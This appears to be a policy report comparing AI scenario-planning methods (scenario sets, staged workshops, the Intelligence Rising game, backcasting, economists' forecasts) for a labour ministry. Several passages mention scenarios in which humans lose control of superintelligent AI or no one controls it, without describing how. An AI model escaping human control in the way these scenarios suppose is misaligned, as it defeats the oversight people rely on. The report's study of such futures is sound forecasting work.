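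CFG argues that alignment is less important when AI cannot automate research, so its first rule deletes the slow futures in which alignment remains unsolved. As a side effect, someone has solved alignment in every slow future that remains. Marking alignment as "either" in the slow futures would have been more accurate.

The fourth rule is a debatable judgement about likelihood. CFG counts a race as under way if both governments have launched projects of more than $10 billion to outpace each other. Technology firms already spend far more than that, so each government might well spend $10 billion before AI can automate research.

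The rules also allow some odd futures. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can automate AI research but cannot reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. These futures seem less coherent than some that the rules remove.

Staff at CFG then grouped what remained into about ten archetypes, mostly by discussing whether a change in one factor would alter the story enough to matter for a decision. They say they had no fixed number in mind but aimed for at most ten. The final set has five storylines with two endings each. Feedback from outside experts changed some of them. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that the United States and China might instead settle into a long stand-off, and CFG kept both endings.

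### Four trajectories on a single scale

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, uses a simpler design, with scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses.

- Progress stalls: in 2030, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need detailed instructions and checking.
- Progress slows: AI systems do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review the important decisions.
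- Progress continues: AI systems do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, within limits that people set.
- Progress accelerates: AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own plans as circumstances change.

The team reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated past trends to make the scenarios more concrete. It described each trajectory with the OECD's nine capability indicators, which score abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation from 1 to 5. These scores could be combined in almost two million ways, but tying the indicators to one scale leaves four main profiles. Each profile has two variants that show how abilities might advance unevenly. In one variant of continued progress, for example, AI has trouble with memory, and in the other it is useful only in digital work.

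A single scale is easy to explain, and officials can compare new test results with it to see which trajectory AI seems to be following. This scale also includes a halt in progress, which the UK set does not. However, Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. The task lengths METR measures have risen steeply since then, so a stall now would leave AI at a higher level than the paper describes.

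The main weakness is that knowing the speed of progress doesn't help much in predicting who controls AI or what happens to jobs. Continued progress fits both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and the labour ministry would need very different plans for each. GO-Science deals with this by using three speeds of progress and splitting the slower two into contrasting scenarios. It does not split the fastest, so its set has no future in which AI far surpasses human experts and stays under control. CFG's Take-off storyline, by contrast, has two endings, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control.

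As with the overlapping forecasts that the ministry's team collected, the similarities between these sets are weaker evidence than they appear, because the teams influenced each other. GO-Science cites the OECD paper, and Hobbs advised on or reviewed GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. Hobbs and Docherty also contributed comments to CFG, which says its choice of method was confirmed by the first UK set. According to the OECD, the four trajectories then contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

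### How many factors, how many states, and who chooses

The table compares the size of each exercise. The number of pairs is how many comparisons a team would need to make to check every state of each factor against every state of every other factor.

| Exercise | Factors and states | Combinations | Pairs to compare | Finished scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GO-Science, 2023 | 5 factors, 2 states each | 32 | 40 | 5 |
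| CFG | 9 factors, 2 states each | 512 | 144 | 10 endings |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 6 factors, 5 states each | 15,625 | 375 | 5 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 1 main factor, 4 states | 4 | none | 4, plus 8 variants |

For the 2026 scale, six factors with five states each form 15 pairs. Each pair has 25 combinations of states, which makes 375 comparisons. At one minute each, these would take just over six hours, while reading all 15,625 full combinations would take about 260 hours. A team with only 32 combinations might as well read them all, which would also catch conflicts that appear only when three factors are combined.

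Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations. More factors allow finer distinctions, but they also leave more combinations to narrow down by judgement. The first UK screening and the four CFG rules each kept about 41 percent of their combinations. GO-Science then had to choose five from 13, whereas CFG had to reduce 210 to ten. Readers can check CFG's rules, if they are written correctly, but can't easily check the much larger reduction that followed.

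Yes-or-no factors produce sharp contrasts and are relatively easy to settle, but their thresholds can be arbitrary. Under CFG's definition of a front-runner, a company with an 11-month lead and one with a 13-month lead end up in different futures. A five-point scale avoids this but needs five definitions, and GO-Science defines only the two ends. That may be why Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the main text and 2 in an annex. GO-Science's 2023 approach seems sensible for the labour ministry. It used two states to narrow the list, admitting that this was an "unrealistically binary simplification", and then scored the final scenarios from 1 to 5.

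A vote lets many experts take part and stops a small team from keeping its favourites. But voters usually judge one scenario at a time, and nobody is responsible for how well the set works as a whole. Analysts can choose for contrast, but what readers see then depends on what the analysts consider relevant, as it did with open-weight models. The ministry could let its experts vote and then have staff compare the winners. If two differed on only one factor, staff could replace one with the next most popular scenario and publish the reason. They should also publish the rejected combinations, sorted by whether they were impossible, unlikely or less useful.

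### Why a share of scenarios is not a probability

A team chose the five UK scenarios of 2026 because they differ from each other, so the share of them with rapid adoption doesn't measure how likely it is. Three of the five score 4 or 5 for adoption, which a reader might take to mean that rapid adoption has a 60 percent chance. GO-Science doesn't estimate this probability, but it encourages the mistake by saying in its key findings that strong incentives drive rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures".

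Progress clearly slows or stops in two of the four OECD trajectories (50 percent), two of the five UK scenarios (40 percent) and two of CFG's ten endings (20 percent). These percentages differ because each team divided the faster futures into a different number of scenarios. None of the three teams assigned probabilities to its scenarios.

The share of scenarios with a given feature can also move in the opposite direction to the evidence. Three of the five scenarios in the 2023 set scored at least 4 for capability, but only one in the 2026 set does. If these shares were probabilities, the chance of highly capable AI would have fallen from 60 to 20 percent while, according to GO-Science, AI capabilities advanced dramatically. The share fell partly because the team had redefined the scale.

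The share of CFG's combinations that include an outcome does not measure how likely that outcome is. AI can automate its own research in half of the 512 combinations because every yes-or-no factor is a "yes" in half of them. After the four rules are applied, it can do so in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80 percent. This increase does not reflect any new evidence that automated research is likely. Two of the rules remove only futures without it, and one of those does so because CFG considered alignment a less pressing concern in those futures. The original 50 percent is not a forecast either. A binding international agreement that includes both the United States and China also appears in half of the 512 combinations, and few people would give it a 50 percent chance.

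The share can change again when someone uses only part of the set. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its planning and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it wanted to know how the health and care system would cope with advanced AI. All three assume that progress continues or accelerates. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a colleague who sees only those three could easily think the department had ruled out a slowdown.

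## Writing scenarios in stages and playing them out

Officials usually receive a scenario as a finished text, and good writing can keep them from noticing a step that makes little sense. They are more likely to notice it if they have to write the step themselves or act it out against people with different goals. In a staged scenario, participants write a sequence of steps, taking the earlier ones as given when they write each new one. In a tabletop exercise, they play governments, companies or other actors and decide how to respond as events unfold. In backcasting, they start from a future they would like to see and work out how the world could get there.

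### Five stages to superintelligence

The forecaster Eli Lifland ran a scenario-writing workshop with several colleagues. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. In the second session, groups of three read, discussed and revised each other's scenarios. The third session was for open discussion and more revision, and ended with a short round of feedback. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew partly on tabletop exercises.

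Writing in stages forces people to be specific. Someone who believes that AI will soon automate its own development has to say what happens in the year before that, and in the year before that one. She may find that two of her beliefs conflict, for instance that AI agents will run most experiments by 2028 and that a shortage of chips will last until 2030. The organisers also wanted a written record that people could later compare with events. (Each added stage makes the whole sequence less likely, so even a careful writer shouldn't expect all five to come true as written.)

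Twenty-three people filled in the feedback survey, and nearly all called the workshop a good use of their time. They generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they had already wanted to do. The feedback is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from people who chose to attend, and nobody tested whether their forecasts improved. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios publicly, three of them anonymously.

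Romeo Dean and a colleague adapted the format for a student group on AI safety. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers dropped the questions about how likely superintelligence or a catastrophe would be by the end of someone else's scenario. They added forecasts of seven benchmark results for 31 January 2025, which the students entered in private questions on Metaculus.

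Afterwards, the two organisers thought that dropping the probability questions had been an improvement, but that seven benchmarks were too many. They would have allowed much more time or used about three benchmarks: GPQA, a set of hard science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems; and a rating from a website where users compare chatbots. Benchmark forecasts fit well with a staged scenario because everyone can check them on a fixed date. They don't replace the probability questions, though, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree completely about what follows.

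### What the stage question reveals

In Lifland's workshop, readers estimated what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the scenario come true through a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chance that humanity would lose power to AI and the chance of a good future.

Suppose that Ines has written this scenario and Jonas is reviewing it.

1. End of 2027: AI agents complete software projects that would take a person several weeks.
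2. End of 2028: AI agents do most of the coding and experiments at the leading AI companies, while people decide what to study.
3. End of 2029: AI agents decide what to study as well.
4. End of 2030: AI research advances five times as fast as in 2026.
5. During 2032: the first superintelligence appears.

Both of them give a median date before any of this has happened, after stage 2 and after stage 4.

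| What has come true | Ines's median | Jonas's median | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 2035 | 2050 | 15 years |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 2034 | 2047 | 13 years |
| Stages 1 to 4 | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |

Ines's first answer is later than the date in her scenario because the scenario describes one fairly quick path, and she knows many things could delay it.

Jonas moves his date forward by only three years after stage 2, but by another 13 after stage 4, which closes almost all of the gap between his date and Ines's. They mainly disagree about whether AI agents can take over the direction of research and greatly speed it up. If agents can, he accepts most of her conclusion. The two can therefore stop arguing about coding agents and look for evidence from 2027 or 2028 that would show which of them is right about research.

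A small shift may mean that Jonas already expected stage 2, so seeing it happen tells him little. Or stage 2 may surprise him, but he still thinks it has little to do with superintelligence. The organisers can find out which by also asking how likely he thinks stage 2 is. If he says 90 percent, he expected it. If he says 20 percent, he and Ines disagree about what coding agents mean for later progress, and the discussion should start there after all.

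A third reader, Kemal, answers 2050, 2049 and 2046. Even a fivefold speed-up in AI research barely changes his forecast, perhaps because he thinks limited computing power or slow physical experiments will delay the final step. Even if Ines convinced him that stages 3 and 4 are coming, their forecasts would still differ by more than a decade.

The question has a technical weakness, because Stage 4 ends in 2030 without superintelligence. A reader who first said 2029 must now give a later date, even if the scenario has otherwise confirmed her view of how AI develops. Asking for the probability of superintelligence within five years of each stage would avoid this. But the student group was glad to drop that kind of probability question, so a team with little time may prefer the simpler version.

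### Roles, moves and rulings

In a tabletop exercise, teams of players decide what each actor does, whereas a staged scenario leaves those decisions to one writer. The labour ministry could set up four teams to play the ministry, the country's largest payroll supplier, the clerical union and an insurer. Each team receives a short description of its goals and resources. In every turn, which might represent six months, the teams negotiate and then write down their moves, some of them secret. The facilitator decides what happens as a result, sometimes using dice, and describes the new situation.

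In an invented first turn, the ministry cuts its clerical courses. The supplier secretly moves its switch to automated processing from 2028 to 2027, and the union calls a strike at payroll offices. The facilitator rules that the strike will delay the switch if a die roll is four or higher. The roll is two, so thousands of payroll clerks lose their jobs a year early. The ministry's team realizes that it has no plan for trainees who are halfway through a course.

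The debriefing comes straight after the last turn. In Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox's own game, described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), the organisers first reveal everything that happened in secret. Players then assess how well they met their role's goals, say what surprised them and record any rulings they disagree with.

That game became Intelligence Rising, which is probably the best-documented tabletop exercise on AI. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A team may take two policy actions of any kind, from a treaty to a cyberattack, and it divides its research effort between two lines of AI technology, each with several levels. The last level is "radically transformative AI", which would change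 society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team reaches it, a dice roll usually determines whether its system is safe.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, and at least 39 included some people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so. The three facilitators grouped what they remembered into 12 recurring patterns, including these:

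- Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it in their own research.
- Teams use cyberattacks to steal research, and the victims often find out only near the end.
- Companies side with their own country's government. The side that is losing the race may use military force to stop the other from deploying its system.
- Disruptions to the supply of chips slow AI progress without stopping it.
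- Several teams often reach the last level in the same final turn, so there is no single winner.

Agreements that players drafted in a hurry near the end often broke down because someone cheated. The best outcomes came when states built trust early, verified that others kept their promises and sometimes paused before the last level to check that AI was safe.

Some of the 12 patterns result largely from the game's rules. One is that governments react slowly and late. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and a government team with two policy actions a turn can't do much at once. The rules also tell each team how to win, which encourages racing. The late discovery of stolen research is more informative, because the rules allow theft but don't make players neglect their defences.

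The findings about China need even more caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the US government. But most players came from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. These portrayals show how the players imagine China's leaders, which could matter for Western policy, but they are poor evidence of what those leaders would do.

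### A government exercise in Ottawa

Governments often discuss scenarios without turning them into a game. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies, and they worked partly in breakout groups.

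The organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers to get 30 possible scenarios, and chose five. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI stays just short of human-level ability in all areas, while countries and companies come to depend on it. In the other three, superintelligence arrives by 2030 and is controlled by several developers, one developer or nobody.

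Cass-Beggs and da Mota set likelihood aside and favoured extreme futures because governments had neglected them. They consider reliable human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely on this timescale, but they included that scenario because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. That seems a good reason to ask what would follow if those companies and policymakers succeeded.

One result was a dilemma that a single forecast would not have revealed. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals, but adopting it too fast may make critical systems fragile and give the country's own people less influence over decisions. No country can easily keep to a sensible pace unless others do the same.

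International cooperation is the main response proposed for all three futures with superintelligence. People can easily agree on this in a discussion because nobody present has to play the rival government that refuses. In Intelligence Rising, players found cooperation one of the hardest things to do, and it often failed when they left it until late. A government whose discussion ends with this recommendation could test it in a short game, with one team playing the least willing partner.

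### Working back from a good future

Backcasting starts with a desired future and works backward to the present. For example, a labour ministry might want most former clerks to have work in 2040 that pays at least as well as their old jobs. Its team would ask what must have been true in 2035 for that to happen, then in 2030, and finally what the ministry must have done in 2027. If the team worked forward from the present instead, the number of possible paths would grow rapidly, and its scenarios might never get far from current trends.

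*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-hour workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, each with a description of a world in 2045 where AI helps people flourish. In "Rising Choir", an AI tool gathers everyone's opinions and makes direct democracy possible at every level. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them.

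Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how this surprisingly good world came about. The group had to explain which actions mattered most between 2025 and 2030, what followed from them, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a representative of each group as if they were the book's author. Over lunch, the organisers presented three historical cases, on job losses from industrialisation, investment booms and busts, and monopolies. The groups then revised their paths.

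The Singularis group found a plausible first step. Patients with chronic diseases would ask for AI implants, regulators would approve the implants as treatment, and some would give people abilities that nobody had before. This makes a remote and rather strange future relevant to regulators today, who would have to decide where treatment ends and enhancement begins.

The other group spent much of its morning doubting its scenario, Rising Choir, in which the world economy grows twentyfold by 2045. That would take growth of about 16 percent a year from 2025. Participants pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity and that several large countries expect their populations to shrink. Such objections are useful, but they leave less time for finding a path to that future. An earlier RAND exercise, on ending road deaths in the United States, had an easier start because everyone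 there already supported the goal. Lempert and colleagues suggest letting participants create their own futures, which might take a second day.

The organisers also believe that the historical cases broadened the discussion, because the afternoon groups talked less about flaws in the scenarios and more about how institutions might change. The cases may have caused this shift, but by then the participants had also spent a morning with the scenarios and heard from the other group. There was no formal evaluation. For future workshops, the organisers propose surveys before and after, and a comparison with groups that are not given the historical cases.

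Backcasting is also openly one-sided. It can show that at least one believable route leads to a good future and which early decisions keep that route open, but not how many routes lead to worse futures.

### What play can and cannot show

Games are good at producing moves that planners have overlooked, such as the payroll supplier's change of date. They also expose conflicting assumptions. The ministry may assume that employers will pay for retraining while employers assume that the state will, and the two teams will discover this when one asks the other for money. When a team has to act but has nothing to write down, everyone can see that a plan is missing. These discoveries are useful even if the game's story is unlikely, because the same gap could matter in many other futures.

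How often something happens in a game can depend on odds the facilitator chose. Suppose one facilitator lets the union's strike succeed on a die roll of four or more, and another requires a six. If the union strikes once per game, then over 12 games the first should see about six successful strikes and the second about two. Neither result is evidence of how often real strikes succeed.

Some evidence does support using role play to forecast. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with each other predicted the decisions much more accurately. A ministry could reasonably use a short role play to forecast how a union will respond to a particular announcement, and check the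 answer afterwards. Intelligence Rising is much less like those tests, because it covers years of decisions and uncertain technical progress, and one wrong ruling early on can change the rest of the game.

The facilitator's influence is hard to remove because somebody has to judge moves the rules don't cover. Avin notes in his survey of methods that role play depends heavily on the facilitator's skill and the participants' knowledge. In Intelligence Rising, the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons. They also compared notes regularly, so their impressions are not independent.

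Organisers have several partial remedies. Players can challenge rulings in the debriefing, and larger games may use a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge moves. Intelligence Rising's facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each of the 43 games, but only 17 forms exist. A fourth researcher, who had not facilitated any games, asked each of the three facilitators to list lessons alone before they compared them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build and run their own games, which would be a better check than any of these remedies.

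Players and designers may also prefer an exciting story. Avin warns that entertaining role-playing games can share the faults of fiction, which tends towards extremes. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, partly for drama and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They say so in every debriefing. (Real progress later turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates, but they had not intended the pace as a forecast.)

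The early version also gave players a rule of thumb for unusual moves. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10 percent chance of happening. In a game with 40 actions, that allows about four surprises. This limit is sensible, though players can easily misjudge what is unlikely for a president or a chief executive. In the debriefing, the ministry could ask its players which moves they would have made with real jobs at stake.

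Most organisers can run only a few games, since each needs a facilitator and several hours of busy people's time. If the union wins three games out of ten, the 95 percent interval for its rate of winning runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and this applies only to games with the same rules and similar players. Shorter decision games, in which participants respond to a written situation in one or two hours, are easier to repeat with many groups. Repetition narrows the interval but does not correct any bias in the rules. If the labour ministry can run two full games, it would probably learn more by changing the facilitator and the opening event for the second than by repeating the first.

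## Putting probabilities and scenarios together

With five scenarios and no likelihoods, the labour ministry can test its plans against each future but can't tell how much to spend on preparing for any of them. Some planners leave likelihoods out because they think numbers narrow people's attention. Others reply that readers will supply their own numbers anyway.

### The case against likelihoods and the case for them

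Suppose the ministry's team gives Augmented Growth a 45 percent chance and Take-Off 5 percent. Busy officials will probably read the first closely and skip the second, although Take-Off could do far more damage. The ministry would then be choosing what to prepare for based on an afternoon's guesswork. Sarma and colleagues would treat AI futures like defence contingencies. They warn against planning around comfortable futures merely because they seem probable, since tools developed for hard futures often work in easier ones too.

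Officials will have probabilities in mind even if the scenarios leave them out. One may privately give Take-Off a 1 percent chance and another 40 percent, and they will argue about the budget without noticing that they disagree only about that figure. If the team publishes an estimate, people can at least challenge it. The estimate often doesn't need to be precise. The ministry's retraining scheme was worth its cost above a probability of 12.5 percent, so an official who says 20 percent and one who says 50 percent should both fund it.

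A team can go some way towards meeting both concerns by discussing the scenarios first and collecting probabilities privately afterwards.

### Threshold 2030

On 30 and 31 October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for a conference called Threshold 2030. Metaculus and Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, hosted it with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The participants came from universities, AI companies and bodies such as the UN and the OECD. The organisers gave them three scenarios for AI in 2030:

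- Improved versions of the language models of 2024, which still depend on people for direction.
- Systems that outperform people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks but struggle to combine tasks, and so need oversight.
- Systems that outperform people at all cognitive work and could replace them in nearly every job.

On the first day, participants set aside their own expectations about AI and wrote about how each scenario would affect jobs, prices, inequality, law and government. In the first scenario, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative work. In the third, they described unemployment as high as 40 percent, with governments paying everyone a basic income.

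On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams about productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. A diagram might connect a measurable quantity, such as the typical length of a clinical trial in 2030, to the rules for testing drugs with AI, and those rules to productivity growth. The groups also estimated some of the measurable quantities, assuming the third scenario had come true.

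The conference's other forecasts used the participants' own expectations. Participants expected that by 2030 there would be 6 percent more physicians, 9 percent fewer programmers and a stable share of income going to workers. The organisers also reported a predicted 2 percent increase in global unemployment, which could mean two percentage points or one-fiftieth of the existing rate, both far from 40 percent.

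Participants also debated whether workers' share of income would rise or fall by 2030. One side expected AI to take years to spread, while the other pointed to call centres and content creation, where automation had already begun. The group moved towards expecting little change, partly because the share had stayed flat through earlier upheavals such as the internet.

The 40 percent and the 2 percent need not contradict each other, because the 2 percent was not conditional on the third scenario. A forecaster can believe that AI able to do every office job would cause mass unemployment, but that such AI is very unlikely by 2030, so her overall forecast will stay close to present conditions.

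### Checking that the numbers fit together

Whether she is consistent depends on how likely she thinks the extreme scenario is. Suppose she expects unemployment to rise by 30 percentage points in that scenario and by 1 point otherwise, and her overall forecast is a rise of 2 points. (All these numbers are invented.) If *p* is the chance of the extreme scenario, then:

2 = 30*p* + 1(1 − *p*)

This gives 29*p* = 1, so *p* is about 3.4 percent. The organisers can ask her whether she accepts that figure. If she does, her three answers are consistent. If she thinks the chance is nearer 20 percent, her overall forecast should be a rise of 6.8 points, and she has to change at least one of her numbers.

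Many participants would probably reject 3.4 percent. People can easily write a vivid account of a world without office jobs, then forecast unemployment later the same day by extending the past trend. Asking the question at the conference, while participants still remember their reasons, would show how many had done this.

The check works only if the forecasts are averages. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance to a rise of 30 points and an 80 percent chance to a rise of 1 point has an average forecast of 6.8 points but a median of 1 point. Her median would still be 1 point if she gave the 30-point rise a 40 percent chance. Organisers who collect medians should therefore also ask for a high estimate, such as the value each forecaster thinks has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded.

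### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both kinds of forecast and for the probabilities that connect them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public about the American economy. The survey took eight hours on average.

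The study has three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all clerical workers. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario closest to reality. One of the three has to be closest, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

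The table shows their median forecasts for 2030. The fifth column is the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by each scenario's probability. For economic growth, that is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent.

| Forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual economic growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
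| Adults working or looking for work | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The first three rows fit well, but the last two do not. The overall productivity forecast equals the forecast for slow progress, even though the economists gave slow progress less than a 50% chance. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the medians in a row can come from different people. Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers and invited people whose own answers conflicted to revise them, which changed the group's results only slightly.

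Some conflicts remained when Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts. A respondent might be so certain about growth overall, and so uncertain about growth with rapid progress, that no forecast for the other scenarios could reconcile the two. They left such answers out of one analysis. These made up 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, according to the main text, but about 6 to 16 percent in an appendix table. For the public, the table shows 22 to 42 percent. The fitted curves may have caused some of these conflicts.

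#### Effects on work

If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in early 2025. Expected unemployment is only 6 percent, because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. The labour ministry should therefore watch participation as well as unemployment, or it could miss much of the change.

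Comparing scenarios also gives a rough estimate of AI's effect. Forecast labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2 percent with slow progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. Among the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. They acknowledge that the two futures may differ in ways other than AI.

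The economists' 6 percent and Threshold 2030's 40 percent conflict more directly than the two Boston figures do, because both assume very capable AI. Different definitions explain part of the gap. Karger and colleagues told respondents that laws, social norms or technical difficulties might delay the use of AI, whereas the Boston scenario described systems ready to replace people. The economists also expected adoption to take a long time, as it had with electricity and personal computers. Karger and colleagues also suggest that displaying historical data prominently in the survey may have kept forecasts too close to past trends.

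#### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues divided the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. About 79 percent came from each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 5 percent from their uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Another 16 percent came from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. On this evidence, a ministry would learn more by asking economists how employers will use very capable AI than by asking when it will arrive.

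Two economists may have imagined different systems when they read "rapid". The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement about which of these will happen as disagreement about economics. That probably matters little for growth, since their median forecasts are only 0.6 points apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary (2026), which has the same title as the paper, calls the respondents "leading economists". That description is generous, since only two of the 69 came from the study's group of well-known economists, and the respondents were younger and less often cited than the economists invited. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 completed the survey.

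The probabilities may already be out of date. In February 2026, the institute put a shorter version of the survey to its LEAP panel, whose median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. The forecasts of growth with rapid progress were similar, at 3.0 and 3.3 percent. METR's 16-hour measurement in May also suggests that AI is now close to the coding ability described in the slow scenario, although the study has a stricter standard, requiring AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. Because the study keeps the two kinds of forecast separate, a ministry can update the probabilities without repeating the economic forecasts.

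### What five or six answers can support

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a similar combination with far fewer people. Their two-day AI Pathways workshop had about 20 participants and used four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed mainly in how suddenly AI advances, whether one developer or several lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

Experts identified developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top 20 or so, workshop participants looked for US government policies or agreements between AI companies that might make a difference, and turned them into forecasting questions, which mixed teams of experts and experienced forecasters then answered.

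One group also wrote a story for a scenario in which a pause in AI development holds. It begins with OpenAI releasing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which is close to what happened. A terrorist cell then uses AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, an Interpol task force discovers the plot, and public alarm leads to a treaty. This exact story is extremely unlikely to come true, but a pause could happen in many other ways. Anyone asking for a scenario's probability therefore has to say which of those other ways count.

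An average of five or six people answered each question. The median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 or 68 percent, depending on policies for AI hardware. Suppose six people had answered 20, 35, 45, 57, 70 and 85 percent, which gives a median of 51. If they were a random sample from a larger group of similar experts, the range from 20 to 85 would have a 97 percent chance of including that group's median, and the range from 35 to 70 only a 78 percent chance. The 17-point difference could therefore easily be due to which experts took part.

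The comparison is stronger if the same people answer both questions. If a policy made no difference and each person was equally likely to give a higher or lower figure for it, all six would give a lower figure only once in 64 times. That result would be fairly good evidence that similar experts expect the policy to reduce the number of developers, but not of the size of the reduction. Metaculus says its figures have "low to moderate resilience", so more time or information could change them considerably. The ranked list of developments is probably more useful to policymakers than the percentages.

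Questions about policies pose a further problem because a government that adopts strict hardware rules is probably responding to an alarming event, which may also affect the number of developers. A forecast that accounts for this event will not isolate the effect of the rules. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt each policy. With this instruction, the median economist expected support for retraining to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points overall and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, by 1 point if AI progress is rapid.

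### Indicators that separate scenarios

A ministry that does not yet know which scenario is coming can still choose indicators to watch. A good indicator is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. Suppose the ministry gives equal chances to Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth, two GO-Science scenarios with very different outcomes for office workers, and considers three indicators for 2028. The numbers in this example are invented.

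| Indicator | Chance in Transformation Economy | Chance in Augmented Growth | New chance of Transformation Economy if it happens | New chance if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of employers use AI for some clerical work | 85% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Job adverts for clerks fall twice as fast as for other office staff | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| A large employer dismisses all its clerks within a year | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

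If the fall in job adverts happens, the new chance is 60/(60 + 15), or 80 percent. If it doesn't, the new chance is 40/(40 + 85), or 32 percent.

The second indicator is the best one to monitor because either result would change the ministry's view of which of the two scenarios is coming. The first would attract plenty of attention but wouldn't help the ministry tell the scenarios apart. The third would be striking, but it has only a 5.5 percent chance of happening, and its absence would mean very little. Causal diagrams like those from Boston are a good source of candidate indicators, since they connect outcomes to things that people can measure earlier.

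Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI research that AI systems have substantially automated as an indicator of very rapid progress. If the share passes 50 percent, they would reconsider plans that assume a long wait for AGI. Outsiders would find this hard to measure, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may be reluctant to share the data.

### Why good indicators may not settle a dispute

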